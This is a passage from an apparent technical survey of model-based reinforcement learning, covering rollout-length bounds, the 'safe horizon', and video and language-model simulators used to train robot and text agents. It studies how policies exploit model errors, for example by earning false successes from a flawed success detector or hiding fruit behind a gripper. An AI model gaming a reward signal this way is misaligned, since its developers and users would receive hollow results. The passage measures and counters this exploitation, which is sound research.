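Janner and colleagues wanted a guarantee that the actual score is at least the virtual score minus some amount C. Any improvement in the model larger than C would then be a real improvement. They express C through two quantities. The model error ε_m is the total variation distance between predicted and real outcomes, averaged over the states that the data-collecting policy visits (at the worst time step). The policy change ε_π is the largest total variation distance, in any state, between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the data-collecting policy. If r_max is the largest possible reward, then for full-length rollouts

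actual score ≥ virtual score − [2γr_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² + 4r_max ε_π/(1−γ)].

With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and both errors at 0.01, the amount in brackets is 598, although no policy can score more than 100.

For branched rollouts, the virtual score becomes a branched score. This is the return from following the old policy in reality up to some point and then the new policy in the model for k steps. The guarantee is

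actual score ≥ branched score − 2r_max[γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1−γ)² + (γᵏ + 2)ε_π/(1−γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)].

Adding one step to the rollout shrinks the terms in the bracket that contain γᵏ by a total of γᵏε_π/(1−γ), because less of the score now depends on the old policy. It also increases the last term by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ), because the model has one more step in which to go wrong. Since γᵏ is at most 1, the increase is always at least twice the decrease. The guarantee is therefore strongest at k = 0, where the model is not used.

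The 2ε_π in the last term causes this problem. It comes from assuming the worst about how the model performs once the policy changes, as if nothing the model had learned carried over to new behaviour. Janner and colleagues tested this assumption by training models on one policy's data, then improving the policy without refitting the models. The models' prediction loss rose as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly for models trained on more data.

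They therefore replaced ε_m + 2ε_π with ε_m′, the model's error on the states that the current policy visits:

actual score ≥ branched score − 2r_max[γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1−γ)² + γᵏε_π/(1−γ) + kε_m′/(1−γ)].

An extra step now strengthens the guarantee as long as γᵏε_π is larger than ε_m′. Suppose γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1. If ε_m′ is 0.05, the best rollout length is 69 steps. If ε_m′ is 0.09, the best length is 11 steps. If ε_m′ is 0.1 or more, the best length is zero again.

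This formula isn't suitable for setting k. Even at 69 steps, the length that gives the tightest guarantee, the real score could fall 1,690 points short of the imagined one, on a scale that ends at 100. Janner and colleagues measured how prediction loss grows as the policy changes, but their measure of policy change differs from the formula's, so their results don't supply a value for ε_m′. The argument explains why a k above zero can be worthwhile, but Janner and colleagues chose the lengths they used by experiment.

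### Rollout lengths in practice

On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to reach the score that SAC alone reached in 3 million. SAC sped up only slightly when given a similar number of updates per real step but no imagined data, so most of the gain came from the model.

On the one-legged Hopper, the best schedule started training with one-step rollouts and then lengthened them steadily to 15 steps. Using one-step rollouts throughout preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps still worked but did worse than short ones, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

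Janner and colleagues also tested for exploitation by comparing a trained Hopper policy's returns in the model with its returns in the real environment. The returns matched closely, and across their other tasks the model tended to underestimate the real returns. But the same kind of model predicted poorly over long rollouts. When they replayed one 450-step sequence of actions in it 1,000 times, the predictions spread out and the regular hopping motion faded. They conclude that a policy may not exploit the model at all if the rollouts are short enough.

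The test doesn't isolate the effect of short rollouts, because MBPO also uses an ensemble and keeps adding the policy's own real experience to the log. If the policy exploited a model error early in training, its real experience would have supplied the data to correct that error. Repeating the test with a fixed log, or with long rollouts and the same supply of fresh data, would have separated these explanations.

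Short rollouts also don't help when single-step predictions are bad. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) rebuilt MBPO with one-step rollouts and reproduced its success on six OpenAI Gym tasks. But on six of 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine, MBPO did no better than a random policy. Without the imagined data, SAC learned all six. The model's error, relative to the size of the correct answer, settled well below 25% on the Gym tasks. On the failed tasks it settled above 25%, and above 100% for the hopping robots. The follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), points out that errors can't accumulate over a one-step rollout, so something else must cause these failures. It reports simple changes that fix MBPO in one representative environment.

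Newer models can often run for longer. *WIMLE* (2026) uses rollouts of one to eight steps, chosen separately for each task, and stays stable at up to 40 steps on a humanoid hurdling task. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), which trains robot policies that take images and instructions as input, longer rollouts gave better policies over the range tested. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a latent world model's error after 75 environment steps was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. Accuracy declined more clearly in *Rollback* (2026), where a video model's average pixel error rose from 6.8 in the first quarter of rollouts of 150 to 275 frames to 11.8 in the last quarter. The method therefore also branches from real observations.

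The last two measurements replayed recorded actions. A policy trained in the model could choose actions for which the predictions fail much sooner.

### Consequences beyond the end of the rollout

Suppose a robot grips a cup too loosely and drops it 20 steps later. A five-step rollout ends with the cup still in the robot's hand, so the imagined rewards don't reflect the mistake. The policy can learn to grip more tightly only if the value function already gives loosely held cups a low value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this combination of short rollouts and a value function as trusting the model only near states the agent has visited and relying on the value function for the rest.

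That function can be wrong too. Offline, it may never receive corrections for the states where rollouts end, which causes the edge-of-reach problem. It may also have learned from behaviour unlike that of the policy it evaluates. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) took a value function trained alongside a weak policy for a simulated running dog and applied it to a much better policy. The function predicted nearly the same low value for every episode, however well the dog ran.

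Planners that look only a few steps ahead face a similar problem. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner that imagines 5 steps when its target is 20 steps away, so none of its imagined states can reach the target. Of several changes tested, only lengthening the rollout extended the planner's range beyond 10 steps.

A value function can also pass on the model's errors. One example is the machine that earns 1 point per step and has a 1% chance per step of breaking, simulated by a model trained on data with no breakdowns. A one-step rollout from a working machine predicts 1 point and that the machine will still work. At γ = 0.99, training therefore sets the machine's value to 1 plus 0.99 times the same value, which settles at 100, while the actual score is about 50. A rollout of thousands of steps would give the same wrong answer. Branching keeps the model close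 to real states, where its predictions should be better, but it doesn't shorten the effective horizon over which the remaining errors add up.

### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a limit on the effective horizon itself. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest total variation error for any state and action. The theorem rules out ε-exploitability, meaning that no two policies can be ranked in opposite orders by more than ε points each way, as long as

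1/(1−γ) ≤ ((1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2.

The right-hand side is called the safe horizon. Its derivation starts from the tight simulation lemma. With h for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), Lobel and Parr's bound on any policy's score gap becomes

B = h(h−1)δ / (1 + (h−1)δ).

Now suppose that policy π beats π′ by more than ε in reality, while π′ beats π by more than ε in the model. Adding these two differences and grouping the terms by policy gives

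(actual score of π − virtual score of π) + (virtual score of π′ − actual score of π′) > 2ε.

Neither bracket can exceed B, so such a pair can exist only if B is larger than ε. Setting B equal to ε and multiplying out gives h² − (1+ε)h + ε − ε/δ = 0, and the larger solution is the safe horizon.

With ε = 1, an error of δ = 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and δ = 0.001 gives about 33. Cutting the error tenfold therefore extends the safe horizon only about threefold. The paper's rule of thumb is that a horizon below √(ε/δ) is safe, so the safe horizon grows roughly with the square root of accuracy.

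The safe horizon grows this slowly because ε is a fixed number of points while the highest possible return, h, keeps rising. If ε is instead a tenth of that return, the same bound gives a safe horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ), which grows almost in proportion to 1/δ.

| Largest model error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 point | Safe horizon, tolerance of 10% of the highest return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
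| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

The fixed tolerance suits harms such as crashes, which are no more acceptable in a longer task, while the proportional tolerance suits tasks where only the overall success rate matters.

The theorem's limit can't be improved without further assumptions. For example, suppose a machine has a red and a blue button and earns 1 point per step while it works. In reality, each press of the red button has a 1% chance of breaking the machine for good, but in the model the blue button carries that risk instead. With an effective horizon of 11, always pressing blue scores 11 in reality and 10 in the model, while always pressing red scores 10 in reality and 11 in the model. The model therefore ranks red 1 point above blue, when red is actually 1 point worse.

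Most models do better than the theorem's worst case. In the toy environment, where the maximum return is 10, the largest inversions were 0.66 and 4.35 points, compared with the 8.79 and 8.52 the theorem allows. Exceeding the safe horizon may therefore cause no harm.

The larger practical problem is that engineers rarely know δ, because, as in the simulation lemma, it has to cover every state and action. For a single state and action, it takes about 3,000 trials without seeing an outcome to conclude with 95% confidence that its probability is at most 0.001. A small environment with 1,000 states and four actions would need 12 million trials, and a robot with a camera can rarely repeat a trial from the same state, because it almost never records the same image twice. Janner and colleagues' ε_m is an average over visited states, so engineers can estimate it from held-out data, but only for the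 policy that collected the data.

Engineers can shorten the effective horizon by lowering γ, and Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues recommended this when data is scarce. But the policy then gives little weight to later consequences. At an effective horizon of 11, a reward 50 steps away keeps less than 1% of its value.

### Correcting the model with fresh data

For tasks too hard to learn from random play, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed online training that starts with an untrained model and policy and repeats rounds of data collection and training until the policy has mastered the task. One round was enough for both of their games.

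If the cart's first log has ten fast moves and no tips, training chooses the fast policy, but fresh data can correct the model. Ten real episodes of that policy contain about 18 fast moves, and the chance that none of them tips the cart is about 1%. If four of them tipped it, the tipping rate in the combined log would be 14%. With γ = 0.9, the fast policy's value in the model would then fall from 0.9 to 0.66, below the slow policy's 0.73, and training would switch to the slow policy.

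When a model undervalues a policy, the error can last indefinitely. Suppose the cart tips on only 5% of fast moves, so the fast policy is better, scoring 0.81. About 9% of engineers would see two or more tips in their first ten fast moves. Their models would undervalue the fast policy, training would choose the slow one, and later rounds would record no fast moves to correct the error. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested adding curiosity, by rewarding the policy in the real environment for reaching situations that the model predicts badly.

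Retraining the model may also leave exploits that the policy hasn't used yet. For example, a maze model might have ten walls that the agent can wrongly pass through. The policy learns the highest-scoring shortcut, a real run reveals the error, and retraining corrects that wall. The next policy can then use one of the other nine. Correcting them all could take ten rounds of real failures, which may be acceptable in a video game but not in a hospital. Retraining a neural network can also introduce errors in predictions that used to be correct.

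*Rollback* measured the effect of one such update on a robot task that resembles curling. After its video model trained on new real experience, pixel error fell on all 64 held-out episodes, from an average of 19.52 to 12.96. The comparison again replayed recorded actions, so it shows that the model became more accurate but not that it is free of exploits.

### Replanning at every step

Like Chua and colleagues' planner, Dream-MPC replans from the real state before every action. It takes five short action sequences from a trained policy and adjusts each one to raise its predicted return minus a small penalty for uncertainty. It then uses the first action of the best sequence. With three-step sequences, this takes 15 model predictions per real step, compared with 9,216 for the sampling planner it replaces.

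Spieler and Behnke looked for exploitation on one task, swinging a two-link pendulum upright. They compared predicted and actual returns over ten episodes for each of three training runs and found only small differences. They attribute this to the short prediction horizon and say replanning may also have helped. However, they didn't run the same test without replanning. This version of the agent also averaged only 147 points out of 1,000, so it seldom earned rewards that the model could overestimate.

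Replanning corrects the planner's information about the current state but leaves the model unchanged. If the model predicts that an agent can walk through a wall, the agent will walk into the real wall, observe that it hasn't moved, and keep planning the same step until someone refits the model.

### Repairing a model from preferences

When new real data is too expensive or dangerous to collect, people may still be able to recognise impossible predictions. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues train the world model on people's judgements about which of two imagined transitions is more realistic. If the model gives the two transitions probabilities a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is a/(a+b). For example, if the model gives a probability of 0.6 to passing through a wall and 0.2 to stopping in front of it, the predicted chance that a person prefers stopping is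 only 25%. If the person does choose stopping, training raises the 0.2 relative to the 0.6.

If comparisons were chosen at random, most would cover transitions the model already predicts well, so RENEW starts more of them from states where an ensemble of three models disagrees. It recalculates the disagreement after each round. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained each ensemble member on 500 recorded maze transitions, then corrected the models with 1,600 labels. Their figures are averages over ten runs.

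| Share of transitions predicted correctly | 5×5 maze | 10×10 maze | 15×15 maze | 20×20 maze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before correction | 83.8% | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| Labels spread evenly | 89.7% | 93.2% | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Labels aimed at disagreement (RENEW) | 96.5% | 97.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

Aiming the labels clearly helped in the two smaller mazes. In the two larger ones, the advantage was about 2 percentage points, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

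A program that knew the true dynamics supplied every label without error, whereas human annotators would make mistakes. The experiments measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty but not the score of any policy trained in it, so they don't show how much exploitation the repair prevents. In the largest maze, the model still got about one transition in 20 wrong, and a single wall that it wrongly treats as passable can be enough to give a policy a shortcut.

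Preferences also provide little information. A model trained from scratch needed about a million preference labels to match one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. On two simple tasks with continuous motion, evenly spread labels beat RENEW's when both methods had enough training updates.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the method for predictions that are visibly impossible, and it suits them. It would be much less useful for the cart, where tipping over and staying upright are both realistic and the model is wrong only about how often each happens. Someone who always picked the more common outcome would teach the model that the cart never tips.

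## False successes in video and text simulators

A simulator trained mostly on successful demonstrations tends to show success whatever the robot does, so it overrates clumsy policies before any optimisation has begun. This bias is separate from the optimiser's curse, which can produce a score gap even if a simulator's errors average out to zero.

### A log with few failures

Suppose a robot's log contains 1,000 attempts to pick up a strawberry. In 900 of them the gripper was well aimed and lifted the fruit, and in the other 100 it closed a centimetre to one side and lifted nothing. If the world model works from images too coarse to show a centimetre, it can't distinguish a good aim from a bad one, so its best prediction for any attempt is a 90% chance of a lift.

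A policy that aims well half the time has a virtual score of 0.9 and an actual score of 0.5, a gap of 0.4. A policy that always aims well has the same virtual score but an actual score of 1, a gap of −0.1. Because the virtual scores are equal, training in this simulator would never improve the robot's aim.

The gap depends on the mix of outcomes in the log. If only 30% of the recorded attempts had succeeded, both virtual scores would be 0.3, below both real scores. Adding failures to the log lowers the virtual score, but it helps training only if the model can connect the failures with the movements that caused them. Raising the temperature has the same limitation, since τ = 1.3 would cut the chance of a lift from 90% to 84% whether the aim was good or bad.

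### Replaying real attempts in video models

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of error in current video models. In one recording, a robot's gripper missed a piece of fruit. Given the opening image and the same movements, a model generated a convincing video of the gripper lifting the fruit.

Their benchmark has 335 recordings of two types of robot and of human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each recording contains several attempts in a row. In the recordings where people did the task or controlled the robot, about 40% of the attempts fail. The model receives the opening image and the recorded movements, and generates the rest of the video without any more real frames. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) then checks the last frame of each attempt against statements about the real outcome,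 such as whether the gripper is holding the cup. A separate score measures how close the arm and the objects stay to their real positions.

The models followed the arm much better than the object. Over the first 30 seconds on one of the robots, IRASim scored 78.8 out of 100 for the arm's position and 29.1 for the object's, while Nvidia's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. All seven models showed the same pattern. This is expected because the commands almost determine where the arm goes, while the object's movement can depend on a few millimetres of contact.

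GE-Sim 2.0, the best model overall on that robot, scored 73 out of 100 for outcomes in the first 30 seconds and 60 over whole recordings. Cosmos 3's score fell from 53 to 33. The models had been trained on recordings in which about 20% of the attempts failed or went badly. Duan and colleagues included these attempts so that the models would learn what mistakes look like.

The outcome score counts both false failures and false successes. In one false failure, the real robot closed every drawer but the generated video left one open. The benchmark therefore shows that outcomes are often wrong, but its main scores don't show how many of those errors are false successes. It also replays fixed movements, so no policy could learn to exploit the models' mistakes.

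### Errors in the success detector

A policy can exploit mistakes in a video simulator's separate success detector as well as mistakes in its dynamics. For example, a robot policy might learn to hide a piece of fruit from the camera behind its gripper if the detector mistakes this for a successful grasp.

In *WoVR+*, the detector is an image classifier, and a rollout is rewarded if any frame is classified as a success. If such a classifier wrongly labelled one frame in 1,000 as a success, and its errors were independent, 23% of failed 256-frame rollouts would earn a reward. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, so the errors would cluster. However, the policy can learn to exploit a single misleading view if it can reach that view reliably. The classifier also runs on generated frames, which may contain distortions that were absent from its training images.

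Engineers can separate the detector's errors from those of the dynamics by running the same attempts in the simulator and in reality, then asking people to label both sets of videos. Suppose the detector reports success in 80 of 100 imagined attempts, people count 65 successes in the same videos, and the real robot succeeds 50 times. The gap is 30 percentage points, of which 15 come from the detector and 15 from the dynamics. Running the detector on the real videos would show whether it also makes mistakes on real footage or only on generated frames. Engineers should compare the results attempt by attempt, because false successes and false failures cancel out in the totals.

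Duan and colleagues ran such checks on their vision-language judge. It accepted every statement when shown the real frame that the statement described, but a judge that accepted everything would also pass that test. In a harder test of 40 events, they replaced each frame with the one from the end of the previous attempt, which had a different outcome. The outcome score fell by 68% on average, whereas a perfect judge should have cut it to about zero. The judge apparently still credited about a third of the wrong outcomes. That may be tolerable in a benchmark that compares models, but would be a serious weakness in a reward.

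### Training robot policies inside video models

Several groups have trained robot policies by reinforcement learning inside video models. The policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They are first trained to imitate demonstrations. An early method, WMPO, then trains the policy in a fixed video model.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, warn that this rewards the policy for exploiting false successes. Their method, WoVR, has four steps:

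1. Record 1,500 attempts by the starting policy and train a video model on them. The model generates eight frames at a time from the planned actions, four recent frames and the first frame of the episode, which helps to keep the scene from drifting.
2. Begin some imagined rollouts from recorded frames just before the point where the starting policy usually fails.
3. Train the policy with GRPO, a method that compares several rollouts from the same starting point and reinforces those with above-average rewards.
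4. Record 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, refine the video model with them, and resume training.

Step 2 is a form of branched rollout, which saves 25 rounds of generation if the policy usually fails around frame 200. Step 4 deals with distribution shift.

The table gives average success rates before and after training for WoVR and two later methods, WoVR+ and HaWMPO. These figures measure final performance, not the gap between imagined and real scores. LIBERO and RoboTwin are conventional physics simulators, so only the rows marked "physical robot" show transfer to real hardware.

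| Method and test | Tested in | Before | WMPO | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WoVR, LIBERO | conventional simulator | 40.5% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| WoVR, Franka arm | physical robot | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| WoVR, Piper arm | physical robot | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |
| WoVR+, two RoboTwin tasks | conventional simulator | 71.7% | – | 92.8% |
| WoVR+, six tasks with ARX-5 arms | physical robot | 39.2% | – | 55.8% |
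| HaWMPO, three LIBERO suites | conventional simulator | 48.7% | 56.8% | 63.7% |
| HaWMPO, G1 robot | physical robot | 67.5% | – | 80.0% |

On LIBERO, reinforcement learning in the target environment with the same 2,500 attempts raised success only from 40.5% to 44.6%, so WoVR improved success far more per attempt. WoVR's lead over WMPO on the Franka arm is about 2.4 standard errors, with 90 trials per method. On the Piper arm, which has less precise control, the lead is only about 1.6 standard errors.

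Tests that removed parts of the method used two groups of LIBERO tasks, where the starting policy succeeded 50.0% of the time. With 1,500 attempts and no refresh of the video model, success reached 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the starting policy raised it to 77.5%, whereas adding 1,000 by the improved policy raised it to 82.5%. Data from the policy's current behaviour therefore helped more than extra data from its old behaviour. Starting every rollout at the beginning of the task gave 79.7%, so the shorter rollouts added about 3 points.

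*WoVR* also plots success in the video model and in LIBERO during training, which comes close to measuring the score gap under optimisation. Before the video model was refreshed with the new policy's behaviour, imagined success could keep rising while actual success lagged behind. Afterwards the two curves were closer. The comparison is imperfect because some imagined rollouts start partway through a task. Still, model exploitation would produce a gap that widens during training and narrows after a refresh.

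### Long tasks and smoother exploration

WoVR+ extends the method to tasks with several stages. The longest task, packing a phone, takes about 700 steps. The robot positions the box, puts the phone in, turns the lid over and passes it to the other gripper, then closes the box.

When *WoVR+* replayed recorded actions in the video model from the start of the task, the model overestimated how often the robot completed the later stages, and the overestimate grew with each stage. In one replay the objects drifted and disappeared. Rollouts that began from real frames at the start of each stage stayed closer to the true completion rates. This experiment directly measures a success bias that increases with prediction depth on a physical robot, but it used recorded actions instead of a policy trained to exploit the model.

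WoVR+ divides the phone-packing task into four stages and trains each separately, starting from recorded frames of the stage's beginning and using a success detector specific to that stage. A single policy learns all four stages and then has to do the whole task without help. In 20 real trials per version, the starting policy packed the phone 30% of the time. The version trained from the beginning of the task with one final reward succeeded 50% of the time, and the version trained equally on all four stages succeeded 75% of the time.

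Shorter rollouts alone weren't enough. Another version also started each stage from real frames, but practised it only as often as a full rollout would have reached it. This version succeeded in 20% of trials, worse than with no training, because it completed the last stage in only 4 of the 18 trials that reached it. The version that practised all stages equally completed the last stage in 15 of 16. So the gain to 75% came partly from more practice on the end of the task, and not entirely from protection against model errors.

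WoVR+ also changes how the policy explores. The policy outputs 16 movements at a time, and adding independent noise to each one makes the arm jitter in ways that are rare in the recordings. WoVR+ adds the same random offset to all 16, which keeps the size of the noise but makes the motion smooth. On a RoboTwin task with a bottle, success rose from 70.7% to 91.8% with the shared offset and to 74.2% with independent noise. On a task with a bell, it rose from 72.7% to 93.8% with the shared offset and to 86.3% with independent noise. Smooth motion may also be a better way to explore in any environment, so researchers would need to repeat the test in RoboTwin itself to learn how much of the benefit came from avoiding the video model's errors.

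Unlimited practice in RoboTwin makes it possible to estimate the planning loss. Policies trained directly in RoboTwin until they stopped improving reached 94.5% on the bottle and 98.8% on the bell. Policies trained in the video model therefore scored about 3 points lower on the bottle and about 5 points lower on the bell.

Another RoboTwin result hints that the simulator is biased toward success. To make extra demonstrations, *WoVR+* kept the successful attempts from 500 real rollouts and from 512 imagined ones with matching starting states. Of the real rollouts, 401 (80%) succeeded, compared with 480 (94%) of the imagined ones. If the same policy produced both sets, the simulator overstated its success rate by about 14 points before any reinforcement learning. Training on the combined successes raised the policy's score on tests with random starting positions from 72.7% to only 76.6%.

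### Reducing the reward for doubtful rollouts

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, use WoVR's type of video model without the refresh in step 4. They add a network that scores each eight-frame chunk from 0 (reliable) to 1 (hallucinated). To train it, they had the video model regenerate recorded attempts, and compared the results with the recordings in appearance, depth and motion, along with a measure of image quality. During policy training the reward becomes

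R̂ = (1 − αH)R,

where R is the detector's reward, H is the hallucination score and α sets the strength of the reduction. This resembles the penalties of pessimistic methods, except that it only affects rollouts that would otherwise earn a reward.

In the main tests, α was 0.3, so even a completely hallucinated success gets a reward of 0.7, while a failed rollout gets 0. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. In a group of eight with one false success and seven failures, the division cancels the reduction exactly, so the false success ends up about 2.5 standard deviations above average whether its reward is 1 or 0.7. The reduction matters when the group also contains a genuine success. If that success has H = 0 and the other six rollouts fail, the reduction moves the genuine success from 1.6 to 2.0 standard deviations above average and the false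 one from 1.6 to 1.2. The method therefore helps training favor reliable successes over doubtful ones, but if a group's only success is false, training still favors it over the failures.

The LIBERO average of 63.7% is 15.0 points above the starting policy, 6.9 above WMPO and 2.8 above the same method without the hallucination score. Adding the score raised success from 69.2% to 77.2% on one group of tasks and from 49.6% to 52.2% on another, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% on the third. Setting α to 1 raised success on the third group to 66.2%, but finding that setting required tests in the target environment, as choosing λ does for MOPO.

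These figures aren't directly comparable with WoVR's. On one group of LIBERO tasks, *WoVR* reports 76.2% without the refresh, whereas Chen and colleagues got 49.6% from their own version, with an almost equally good starting policy. They trained every policy for 200 steps, which may explain some of the difference. On the physical G1 robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, WoVR in 29, and the starting policy in 27. These are too few trials to establish an advantage.

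The hallucination score did well in a small test. People labelled 50 generated chunks as hallucinated or sound, and in a random pair with one of each, the network gave the hallucinated chunk the higher score 94% of the time. Image quality alone ordered the pairs correctly only 31% of the time, worse than guessing, so sharp pictures are no evidence of accurate physics. The test didn't include chunks from a policy trained against the score, which would be most likely to have found cases the score gets wrong.

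### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 shows that training purely in imagination can work on a very long task. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It reached a diamond in under 1% of episodes, but succeeded much more often at earlier steps, such as making stone tools.

Several design choices probably limit exploitation. Imagined rollouts start from recorded play, so the model begins in familiar situations. A penalty keeps the policy close to one that imitates the human players, which discourages strange behaviour that works only in the model. The policy update uses only whether an imagined result was better or worse than expected, not by how much. This is meant to balance tasks with different reward scales, but it also means that a wildly overrated rollout counts no more than a slightly overrated one.

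The recordings cover a wide range of human play, including missed blocks, falls and wrong turns, which should reduce the success bias. The main results are success rates in the actual game. They show that training in the simulator produced skills that were useful in the game, but they don't measure the gap between imagined and real scores or how much each safeguard contributed.

### Language models as simulators

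In a text simulator, a language model receives an agent's action and writes what happens next. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to simulate several text environments, then measured seven agents' success on each task in both the simulator and the original environment. They also replayed the actions from the simulator in the original environment, without letting the agent react to what happened there. These "real" environments are also programs, including WebShop, a mock online shop.

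The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agent's ordinary success rate in the real environment. The table gives averages over the seven agents for one of the simulators.

| Environment | Actual score | Virtual score | Replayed actions | Consistency ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
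| TextWorld (adventure games) | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

In WebShop, up to 92% of simulated successes (20.1 out of 21.8) could hold up in reality. The ratio doesn't measure this share, and it is low mainly because agents succeed less often in the simulated shop than in the real one. The average score gap is therefore negative, at about −8 points. TextWorld has almost no average gap but many false successes. GPT-4o-mini solved every game in the simulator, but only 69% of its solutions worked when replayed in the real games. It solved 97% of the real games when it played them directly and could respond to unexpected results.

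Li and colleagues attribute the poor WebShop result to the variety of search results. The simulator has no access to the shop's catalogue, so it generates made-up products, and an agent may buy something that doesn't exist or never find the item it needs. Starting the rollouts from real search results raised the ratio for GPT-4o from 0.56 to nearly 1. The simulator could predict the later steps once it had the catalogue entries.

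The training data may also help explain the direction of the errors. GPT-4o produced the trajectories, and Li and colleagues kept its failures as well as its successes. In their tests, GPT-4o solved 99% of TextWorld games but only 29% of WebShop tasks. If the training tasks were similar, almost all the TextWorld trajectories were successes and most of the WebShop trajectories were failures. As with the strawberry, one would expect the TextWorld simulator to be too easy for weak agents and the WebShop simulator to be too hard.

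Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, found strong evidence that the TextWorld simulator is too easy for weak agents. They tested the simulators from *From Word to World* with agents of very different ability. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, solved none of 200 TextWorld games in the real environment but 85 in the simulator, a gap of 42.5 percentage points with no optimisation. The gap for the slightly larger Qwen3-1.7B was 34 points, and GPT-5 solved all 200 games in both. The researchers suggest that such a simulator may leave out obstacles or write a plausible success after bad moves. They also used a temperature of 0, which would turn even a 60% predicted chance of success into success every time.

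The consistency ratio can hide errors on individual tasks. One agent in WebShop solved 29 of 200 tasks in reality and 24 through replayed actions, a ratio of 0.83, but only 10 tasks were in both groups. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer a pairwise ratio, the share of tasks solved in reality that the replayed actions also solve. For this agent it is 10 out of 29, or 0.34.

To improve the simulators, the researchers used a fixed language model to compare real and simulated text. This model calculates how probable the recorded next action is after each text, and training rewards the simulator for making the two probabilities equal. Leaving out the product the agent needs would lower the probability, and an overly helpful hint would raise it, so training discourages both. On TextWorld, this cut Qwen3-0.6B's false successes from 85 to 19 and Qwen3-1.7B's from 69 to 34. The pairwise ratio in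 the WebShop example rose from 10 to 14 tasks out of 29, while the simulator's word-for-word accuracy barely changed (from 79.1% to 79.2%). The researchers trained each version of the simulator only once, so some smaller differences may be due to chance.

More varied data can also help. On SciWorld, Li and colleagues compared a simulator trained on 4,000 GPT-4o trajectories with one trained on 1,000 trajectories from each of four agents. With the mixed data, the consistency ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, rose from 0.49 to 0.81. The average for the four agents barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.79.

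All of these tests use fixed agents. In the experiment closest to optimisation, Li and colleagues let WebShop agents try out a purchase in the simulator before making it. The agent bought only if the simulator predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping, up to a set number of checks. Every agent did better with checks than without, but four of the seven did best with a limit of two or four checks and worse with 50. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33% with up to two checks, then fell to 26% with up to 50.

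Li and colleagues say the decline occurs because repeated checks change the agent's behaviour and lead it into situations unlike the training data. Selection could add to the problem. If the simulator wrongly approved 10% of bad purchases, an agent that kept proposing different bad purchases would have a 19% chance of a false approval within two checks and a 65% chance within ten.
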